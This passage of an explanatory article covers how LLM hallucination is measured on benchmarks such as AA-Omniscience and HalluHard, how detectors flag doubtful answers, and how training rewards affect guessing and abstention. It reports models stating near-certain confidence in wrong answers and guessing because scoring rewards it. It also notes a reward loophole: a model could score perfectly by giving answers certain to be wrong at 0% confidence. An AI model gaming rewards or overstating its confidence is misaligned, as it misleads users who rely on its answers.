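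*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a hallucination rate of around 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family on LongFact, which tests long answers on well-documented topics. On the paper's own benchmark, four models from that family had rates of 65% to 85%. Harder questions explain part of this difference. The rest depends on what testers count as an error and what they divide the errors by.

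### One set of answers, three rates

Suppose two models face the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 550 right and 400 wrong, and declines 50. Model B gets 450 right and 50 wrong, and declines 500.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 400/1,000 = 40% | 50/1,000 = 5% |
| Attempted questions | 400/950 = 42% | 50/500 = 10% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 400/450 = 89% | 50/550 = 9% |

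A headline could accurately give model A a hallucination rate of 40% or 89%, depending on how the rate is counted. For someone who has just received an answer, the most useful figure is wrong answers as a share of attempted questions, because it is the chance that the answer is wrong. It is also the "share wrong" in the formula for expected harm. Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly show how often a model guesses instead of declining when it doesn't have the right answer. Model A nearly always guesses in those cases, while model B nearly always declines.

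This last rate can go up when a model improves. If model B learns the answers to 300 of the questions it used to decline, it gets 750 right and 50 wrong, and declines 200. It gives as many wrong answers as before, but its rate rises from 9% to 20% because the denominator is smaller.

For long answers, testers must also choose whether to count false claims or answers that contain at least one false claim. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one falsehood. A set of such answers would have a hallucination rate of about 5% by the first count and about 64% by the second.

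### AA-Omniscience

The 86% for GPT-5.5 comes from a benchmark that uses the third denominator. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000. Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools. A grading model compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis then calculates two main figures:

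**net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions**

**hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)**

Model A would have a net score of 15 and model B a net score of 40, although model A answers more questions correctly. A model that declined every question would score 0, and most models scored below that when the benchmark came out.

GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, more than any other model at the time. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 37% of all questions. Reading the 86% as the share of all answers that were false therefore overestimates the problem by more than a factor of two. On the same version of the benchmark, the rate corresponding to GPT-5.5's 86% was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

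The newest results are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Fable 5.1 at 46.

These figures are enough to estimate how Carbon and Fable 5.1 reached their scores. Fable 5.1, for instance, must have answered about 22% of the questions wrong, because 68 − 22 = 46. The table also includes GPT-5.5, which was tested on the older version. All figures in the table are rounded.

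| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (version 1) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 is similar to model A, and Carbon is similar to model B. A user who can easily check answers may prefer Fable 5.1 because it gives more correct answers. Carbon is safer if nobody will check, since it gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers.

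Argon's 4% rate shows an impressive ability to avoid guessing, but it is weak evidence of how much the model knows. Argon's net score is not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In an earlier version of the ranking, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that knows very little can achieve that by declining to answer almost every question it doesn't know the answer to.

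### HalluHard

AA-Omniscience consists of single questions with short answers. Fan and colleagues wanted a test closer to a real conversation with a professional user, so they collected 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research and medicine and 200 on programming, and had experts in each field review them. Some of the legal questions come from bar exams, and the medical ones from published guidelines. Half of the research questions are about papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half are about papers with more than 1,000.

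A language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two responses, so each conversation has three turns. Each question tells the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims. To limit the cost, the team ran 100 conversations in each of the first three fields and checked up to five claims per response.

An automatic judge searches the web for each cited source and reads the full text, including PDF files. It first checks whether the source exists and the model has cited it correctly, then whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For example, a claim would fail the second check if a model cited the SimpleQA paper to say that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", because the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

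The judge scores answers to the programming questions differently because code rarely cites sources. It looks for software packages, functions or function arguments that don't exist, and counts the whole response as a hallucination if it finds even one. The overall average therefore combines the share of claims that are hallucinated, from the other questions, with the share of responses that are hallucinated, from the programming questions.

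| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5, mostly because of improvements in research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Claude did slightly worse on programming, though both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

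Search was much better at preventing invented references than at making models report their sources correctly. On the research questions, search cut the share of Claude's claims with a missing or wrongly cited source from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, missing or wrongly cited sources fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

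With web search on, at least three quarters of Claude's remaining hallucinations, and nearly nine in ten of GPT-5.2's, cited a real source that did not support the claim. A reader who checks only that the cited source exists will miss these errors. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not directly open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. They also think Claude did better partly because it cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers.

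A true claim with the wrong source attached also fails on this benchmark, so a rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of the claims are false. A wrong source matters much more to a lawyer who has to cite it in court than to someone who only wants to know the rule.

#### Later turns and half-known topics

In the fields where models had to cite sources, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. The model receives the whole conversation as input each time, so its earlier mistakes become part of the text it continues. In programming, the rate fell in later turns. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations usually start with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to make things up.

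A model's hallucination rate can also fall while its number of unsupported claims rises, if its answers get longer. When Fan and colleagues raised Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning effort (how much it works through a problem before answering) from low to high on the legal questions, its rate fell slightly, from 46.2% to 44.8%. But the number of claims they checked rose from 1,184 to 1,454, so the model made about 650 unsupported claims instead of about 550, and a reader would have had more to correct.

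In a separate experiment, the team asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers that were either obscure or made up. The obscure ones were works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models were more likely to decline questions about the made-up items, and hallucinated more about the obscure real ones.

Fan and colleagues suggest that a made-up title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one leaves just enough to prompt a guess. If they are right, testing a model with a fake name is a poor way to find out whether it can be trusted on obscure real subjects, because a model that declines to describe a nonexistent painter may still make up dates for a real one.

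### Errors in the measurements

Some answers that testers count as hallucinations are correct. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong. GPT-5 Thinking with web search reaches 95.1% accuracy on that test, so faulty reference answers could account for more than half of the remaining 4.9%.

Wrong reference answers distort the error counts of cautious models most. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong in the example of models A and B, about 14 of model B's 50 apparent errors would be correct answers that the graders marked wrong, which is more than a quarter. For model A, it would be about 17 of 400, or about 4%. Artificial Analysis writes in its methodology that it corrected or clarified faulty questions for version 1.1, but it does not give the share of questions affected.

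Most benchmarks also use a model as the judge. To test theirs, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. The judge agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0% of the sources but only 87.9% of the content. An older method that uses search snippets instead of full texts agreed with it on 81.8% of the content. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, so some cases were hard for people too.

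The judge's 12% error rate makes low hallucination rates difficult to measure. If the judge makes mistakes equally often in both directions, a true rate of 30% will appear as about 35%, and a true rate of 5% as about 16%. The HalluHard results can therefore distinguish Claude with search from Claude without it, but the same judge would be a poor tool for telling a 2% rate from a 5% rate in a future model.

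Artificial Analysis has used three grading models for AA-Omniscience, most recently OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which it adopted in August 2026. Queen and Zou found that model judges increasingly favour their own text. Grading against a short reference answer leaves less room for bias than an open-ended comparison does, but it would still be useful to know how much the scores of OpenAI's models change under a different grader.

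Models may also have seen the questions in training. Artificial Analysis publishes some questions and keeps the rest private. For version 1.1, it dropped all 600 public questions from the first version. Across 86 models, net scores on the new public questions and the private ones differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

The comparison shows that the two sets are about equally hard. It is only weak evidence that models don't train on the public questions, because Artificial Analysis made it at the launch of version 1.1, when the questions had only just become public and most of the models could hardly have trained on them. If later models do much better on the public questions, the likely reason will be that they trained on them.

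Benchmarks count different things as hallucinations. HalluHard counts unsupported claims, including true ones, while AA-Omniscience counts wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that researchers also use the word for reasoning mistakes and for answers that express uncertainty. Only 23% of the papers they audited treated detecting hallucinations as a separate task from estimating uncertainty.

AA-Omniscience has no separate grade for an uncertain guess, so an answer such as "perhaps 1912, but I am not sure" has to go into one of its four existing categories. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting separate rates for expressed uncertainty, confabulations and semantic illusions. In their tests, about ten rewordings per question were enough for stable results, so measuring these rates would make a benchmark more expensive but still practical.

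### Are the rates falling?

Published rates are a poor guide to progress, because testers replace a benchmark once models do well on it. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how faithfully they summarise documents, introduced a harder dataset after models began to cluster at the top of its leaderboard. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard partly because older tests no longer separated the best models. If each new test starts with high rates, headlines about hallucination can stay much the same from year to year even as models improve considerably.

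Hallucination rates are easier to compare when models answer the same questions. On HalluHard without web search, GPT-5 hallucinated at a rate of 71.8%, and its successor GPT-5.2 at 58.8%. Larger models in the same family also had lower rates than smaller ones, falling from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the HalluHard figures describe the state of the field in early 2026.

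AA-Omniscience covers a longer period. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when the benchmark came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best score was 13. A year later the best score was 54. Version 1.1 changed the questions, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original's. Most models score lower on version 1.1, so the change probably hides some of the improvement.

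Much of the gain comes from models declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about as many questions right as GPT-5.5 did, on a harder set, but gets about 5% wrong instead of 37%. Other developers have put accuracy first. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than either model, but still guesses on most of the questions it can't answer correctly. Hallucination rates show no single trend across the industry because companies have made different choices about when a model should guess.

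On hard factual questions, the best models now give far fewer wrong answers than the best models of late 2025 and early 2026. Developers also report reductions in their own tests. How often people get a false answer in ordinary use is still unknown. All of these benchmarks favour difficult questions, and most everyday questions are easier. But tests with single questions miss errors that build up over a long conversation, and few users ask for a source with every claim.

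## Spotting an unreliable answer before it is used

A benchmark can show that a model gets 5% of hard questions wrong, but not whether the answer a user has just received is wrong. Detectors try to estimate this by giving each answer a suspicion score. If the score is above a threshold, the system can withhold the answer, add a warning or check it further. Most detectors use one of three signals: how much the model's answers vary when it gets the same question several times, the values computed inside the model as it writes, or the confidence it states.

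### Comparing several answers

A model that invents an answer will often invent a different one next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. Their method first samples several answers to the same question, usually ten. It then groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. Finally, it calculates how evenly the answers are spread over the groups:

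**semantic entropy = −sum over groups of (p × ln p)**

Here p is the share of answers that fall in a given group. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, the entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32, or about 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten answers with different meanings would give 2.30 nats. The main version of the method weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counting works about as well.

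The grouping step sometimes causes false alarms. For example, a model sometimes gave the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

Farquhar and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, the same measure as Rabanser and colleagues' discrimination score. Here, AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across 30 combinations of tasks and open models, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while three alternatives scored about 0.69 or 0.70.

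Semantic entropy did much worse in a broader comparison. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, mostly with four small open models. On Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.67, depending on the kind of task. It was calculated from only five samples per question, and the tasks included summaries and code, which are probably harder to group by meaning. But even on question answering it scored 0.63, compared with 0.76 for perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's words are according to the model that wrote it, and needs only one answer.

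Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, so a method that does equally well with a single sample is valuable. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) combined the average and highest uncertainty over the tokens of a single answer into one score. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, they found no statistically significant difference in performance between this score and methods that need many samples.

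### Reading the model's activations

For each token, a model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations. A probe is a small program that learns to predict errors from them. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes for long answers, where true and false details appear side by side. They had open models write thousands of detailed answers, and had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and mark each name, date or citation as supported or not. The simplest probe then learned how much weight to give each activation:

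**suspicion score of a token = σ(w · h + b)**

In this formula, h is the list of activations for the token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. A detail's score is the highest score among its tokens, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. The probe runs while the model writes and adds almost no computation.

A second version also trains adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the model. Adapters can change what the model writes, so the researchers penalised large changes. The AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B were:

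| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

These results are encouraging because the probes were not trained on the medical answers or the maths problems. However, the labels contain errors. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Probes of this kind can also miss a false connection between real things, such as a claim that a scientist won a prize that went to someone else.

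Users of a closed model can't see its activations, but they can run its answer through an open model and probe the open model's activations instead. When Obeso and colleagues tested probes on text from other models, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on text from the probed model itself.

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) studied detectors for answers based on supplied documents and found that probes failed on new data. In RAGTruth, a standard dataset for this purpose, Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers when turning structured data into text, and in about half of its answers on the other two tasks. A rule that flagged all the data-to-text answers and no others had an AUROC of 0.71, almost as good as the 0.75 of the best published detector. That detector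 may therefore have learned mainly to recognise the type of task.

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained their own simple probe, which scored 0.80 on RAGTruth. A probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.51 on another dataset, SQuAD, which is no better than guessing.

The two teams probably got such different results partly because of their training data. Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 answers on many subjects from five models, and their medical test also consisted of long answers full of names and figures. The probe that failed on SQuAD was trained on a single dataset in which the type of task was a strong clue. Obeso and colleagues saw a smaller effect of this kind when they tested probes on long answers. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long ones. A hospital or law firm should therefore test a detector on its own questions before using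 it.

### Asking the model how confident it is

The easiest method is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, which works with any chatbot. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of 98.5% on 123 answers, but only about 102 (83%) were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same kind of test, but was somewhat overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

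GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90% for almost every answer, so these ratings did little to help users find the 21 wrong ones.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) graded models by Brier score. This is usually the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave 50% confidence would score 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and GPT-5 about 0.12, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than older Google models. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation.

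Stated confidence is also a weak way to rank answers. On Llama 3.2 3B, Li and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.58 for stated confidence and 0.68 to 0.69 for three methods that compare samples. Asking a model whether its own answer is true can work better than asking for its confidence. When they did this with Qwen3 8B, the probability the model gave to the word "False" scored 0.77 on question answering, compared with 0.62 for its stated confidence.

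A model's activations can contain better information about its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the pattern of activations that tracks accuracy is almost unrelated to the one that tracks stated confidence. Adjusting the activations so that stated confidence matched the internal estimate of accuracy made the models much better calibrated. Developers can also train a model to report its confidence more accurately.

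### Errors that the model repeats

Comparing samples fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 further answers to each question that a model got wrong. If all 15 meant the same as the original, they called the error self-consistent. They then tested several detectors on repeated and varying errors separately, using science and trivia questions and four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The ranges cover all eight combinations of model and question set:

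| Detector | AUROC on varying errors | AUROC on repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

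Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on repeated errors, because the researchers chose those errors for their lack of variation. Its score was often below 0.5 because some right answers vary a little and so look more suspicious than a repeated error. The probes also did worse, so the activations of repeated errors look more like those of right answers.

Repeated errors may become a larger share of the total as models improve. In the Qwen and Llama families, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. Suppose a small model makes 60 varying errors and 40 repeated ones, and a larger model makes only 20 varying errors but the same 40 repeated ones. A detector that catches 80% of the varying errors and none of the repeated ones would catch 48% of the small model's errors but only 27% of the larger model's.

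A different model can help because it often makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. The last row of the table comes from also running each answer through a second model and combining the two probes' scores. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) instead replace the probabilities in semantic entropy with the raw scores from which the model computes them, and report better detection in cases where semantic entropy fails.

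Researchers use "confabulation" in nearly opposite ways. Farquhar and colleagues use it for an arbitrary error that changes from one sample to the next, while Kim and colleagues use it for an error that survives every rewording. A detector advertised as catching confabulations may therefore miss the errors a reader has in mind.

#### Committed and persistent failures

Some errors may also show up earlier than others in a model's written reasoning. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) studied 23 combinations of models and questions in maths, science and programming. For each, they trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from the model's uncertainty about each token. They gave it the first 128 tokens of the reasoning, then longer openings of up to 2,048 tokens, then the whole text.

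In 14 combinations, an opening section of the text predicted errors better than the whole text. Thoria and colleagues call this committed failure, because they think the model settles on a wrong approach early and the later tokens only add noise. They classed the other nine as persistent uncertainty, in which uncertainty continues throughout the text and the whole text should predict errors best. If they are right, a system could stop a committed failure after a few hundred tokens but would need the whole text in the persistent cases.

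They report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 combinations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they classed a combination as committed only if an opening section did better, which guaranteed success in all 14 committed combinations. The predictions could fail only in the other nine, where six held and three narrowly missed. In most of the committed combinations, the opening section's advantage was also small enough to be due to chance.

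Thoria and colleagues found that agreement among 15 samples predicted errors on graduate-level science questions much better than token uncertainty did, with scores of about 0.78 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. This held in all three combinations they tested, one committed and two persistent, although in theory comparing samples should work poorly for committed failures because the model would keep repeating its mistake. Classing a whole combination as committed therefore doesn't show which of its errors the model will repeat.

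Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the right detector depends on the failure mode. Sampling more answers will usually expose a model that invents birthdays, but if the model has learned a common misconception, more samples will only make its answer look more reliable. Catching a misconception requires checking the answer against another model or a reliable source.

### Withholding doubtful answers

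In selective answering, a system withholds any answer whose suspicion score is above a threshold. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| Given to the user | 810 | 20 | 830 |

The share of wrong answers among those the user sees falls from 10% to 2.4% (20 of 830), and coverage falls from 100% to 83%. Of the 170 withheld answers, 90 were right and 80 were wrong. If the only harm in withholding a right answer is that the user goes without it, the system is worth using when preventing one error matters more than providing about 1.1 right answers (90/80). That is surely true for drug doses but may not be for pub quiz questions.

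A lower threshold catches more errors but also withholds more correct answers. When 10% of correct details are wrongly flagged, Obeso and colleagues' best probe for Llama 3.3 70B catches 72% of the false details in long factual answers, and semantic entropy catches 39%. If these rates held for the 1,000 answers in the example, 3.3% of the answers not withheld would be wrong with the probe, and 7.0% with semantic entropy.

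Withholding a whole answer makes less sense when the answer is long. If an answer contains 20 correct details and a detector has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it will flag at least one 88% of the time. Highlighting the doubtful details is more practical, though it helps only if readers act on the warning.

False alarms also become a bigger problem as models improve. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the same detector flags 16 wrong answers and 98 right ones, so 86% of its warnings are false alarms. Only 4 of the 886 answers that get through are wrong, but users may still find the system irritating.

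Obeso and colleagues tested selective answering on SimpleQA, using a detector to withhold suspicious answers. Without the detector, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Withholding answers raised this accuracy, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, a loss they consider too great for practical use. However, SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, and a model that gets most questions right would have fewer errors to remove.

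### What conformal methods guarantee

A detector's suspicion score doesn't show how many errors a given threshold will miss. Conformal methods choose the threshold from a calibration set, a collection of answers that people have already checked. One version works as follows. The developer collects n wrong answers, ranks them from least to most suspicious, and sets the threshold at the score of the one in position k. The system then flags every answer with that score or a higher one. If there are no ties:

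**chance that a new wrong answer escapes = k ÷ (n + 1)**

To catch 80% of wrong answers, a developer with 99 examples of wrong answers would set the threshold at the 20th-lowest score among them. A new wrong answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 20% chance of falling below the threshold and being missed.

This guarantee holds for any detector, even a poor one. If the suspicion scores are random, the system still catches 80% of the wrong answers, but it also flags about 80% of the right ones. The guarantee therefore limits how many errors the system misses, but not how many correct answers it withholds.

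The 20% is also an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. With any one set of 99 wrong answers, the true miss rate will usually be between 13% and 28%. A larger set narrows this range.

The guarantee depends mainly on future wrong answers resembling those in the calibration set. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that a new wrong answer could just as well have been one of the old ones. If a law firm calibrates a detector on contract questions and then uses it for tax questions, the 20% no longer applies. Nor does it apply if the developer updates the model, or if users ask harder questions because they have come to trust the system.

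Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all kinds of error. If 80% of a model's wrong answers vary between samples and the other 20% stay the same, a detector could catch every error that varies, miss all the others and still meet the 80% target. A developer who knows about such a failure mode can calibrate a separate threshold for it, but needs enough checked examples and a way to recognise which questions it affects.

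## Training models to abstain, to stay consistent and to drop a known error

Detectors filter a model's output without changing the model. Developers can also train the model to decline to answer when it lacks the information, to ignore irrelevant cues or to stop making a particular mistake. The result depends on what the training rewards, and the usual way of scoring answers rewards guessing.

### Scoring that penalises wrong answers

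Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine scored answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which "I don't know" may score lower than an answer containing a hallucination. Developers who want to rank highly therefore have a reason to train their models to guess.

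Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, then:

**expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)**

The result is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9. A model that is 60% sure of a drug dose would gain 0.2 points on average by answering at t = 0.5, but lose 0.6 points at t = 0.75.

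Some school and university entrance exams have long used such penalties, and AA-Omniscience's net score amounts to a penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the threshold, so that a model can adjust how freely it answers. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt the penalty, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair software. In their view, a few special hallucination tests can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

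The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. This table applies four penalties to the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues used in 2025 to compare two OpenAI models:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions | o4-mini, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −212 | −651 |

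The more cautious model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, scores higher than the other once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 4% of the credit for a right one. But even at t = 0.5 it would have done better to decline every question, because fewer than half of the answers it attempted were right. The instructions didn't mention these penalties, and both models might have declined more often if they had.

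Reasoning before answering doesn't always make a model more willing to abstain. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more questions than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, perhaps because reasoning helped them recognise what they didn't know. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined only 1% of questions.

### Rewards for right, wrong and declined answers

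The scoring argument shows that guessing is the best strategy on most tests, but not how much hallucination this causes. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the reward by training the same models with two different ones. The binary reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-way reward gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5.

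During training, the model writes several answers to each question. The software compares each answer's reward with the group's average and makes the above-average answers more likely. Suppose a group contains one right answer, one "I don't know" and two wrong answers. Under the three-way reward, the average is −0.25, so "I don't know" is above average and becomes more likely. If the group instead has two right answers and one wrong one, alongside the "I don't know", the average is +0.25 and "I don't know" becomes less likely. Under the binary reward, declining never scores higher than a wrong answer.

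Wei and colleagues tested the trained models on four sets of factual questions. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B when it received retrieved documents along with each question:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the argument about incentives. The three-way reward led to about 29 fewer wrong answers and about 8 fewer right ones per 100 questions than the binary reward. It is therefore better if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the benefit from a right one.

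Wei and colleagues highlight their result on CRAG, one of the four sets, where wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of all questions. Right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, so the gain did not come only from declining more. However, these figures compare the three-way reward with the model before any further training. The binary reward raised right answers to 60.3%, 3.7 percentage points higher than the three-way reward did.

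Training can also make a model decline too often. R-Tuning, an older method, trains a model to respond "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. In this study, a question counted as unanswerable if all 256 of the model's sampled answers were wrong. Without retrieved documents, R-Tuning cut Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%, but also cut its right answers from 22.7% to 9.8%. The three-way reward produced slightly more wrong answers (12.9%) but almost twice as many right ones (18.6%).

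Even with the three-way reward, this model declined about 91% of the MuSiQue questions, which require combining several facts. It had answered only 8% of them correctly before training, so declining more often was better for most uses. But someone who could easily check the answers might have preferred the model from before training, which gave more than twice as many correct answers.

A penalty of 1 won't suit every use. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi, Wang and Li varied the penalty when training models on logic puzzles. Models trained with low penalties answered freely, while those trained with high penalties often declined. A developer could therefore train one model for a quiz and another for a pharmacy, although a single model that followed a stated threshold would be more convenient.

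### Rewards for accurate confidence

Another option is for the model to answer every question and state how confident it is, which leaves users to choose their own threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with the following reward:

**reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²**

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and confidence lies between 0 and 1. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10% confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99.

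If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward peaks at p², when the stated confidence equals p. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Without its first term, the reward would be only the squared penalty, and a model could get a perfect score by giving answers certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some other penalties cause the same problem even with the first term in place. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given at 0% confidence, would earn 0.

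Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. They also tested the model on six other question sets, including ones on trivia, science and maths.

| | Ordinary reward for right answers | Reward with confidence term |
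|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
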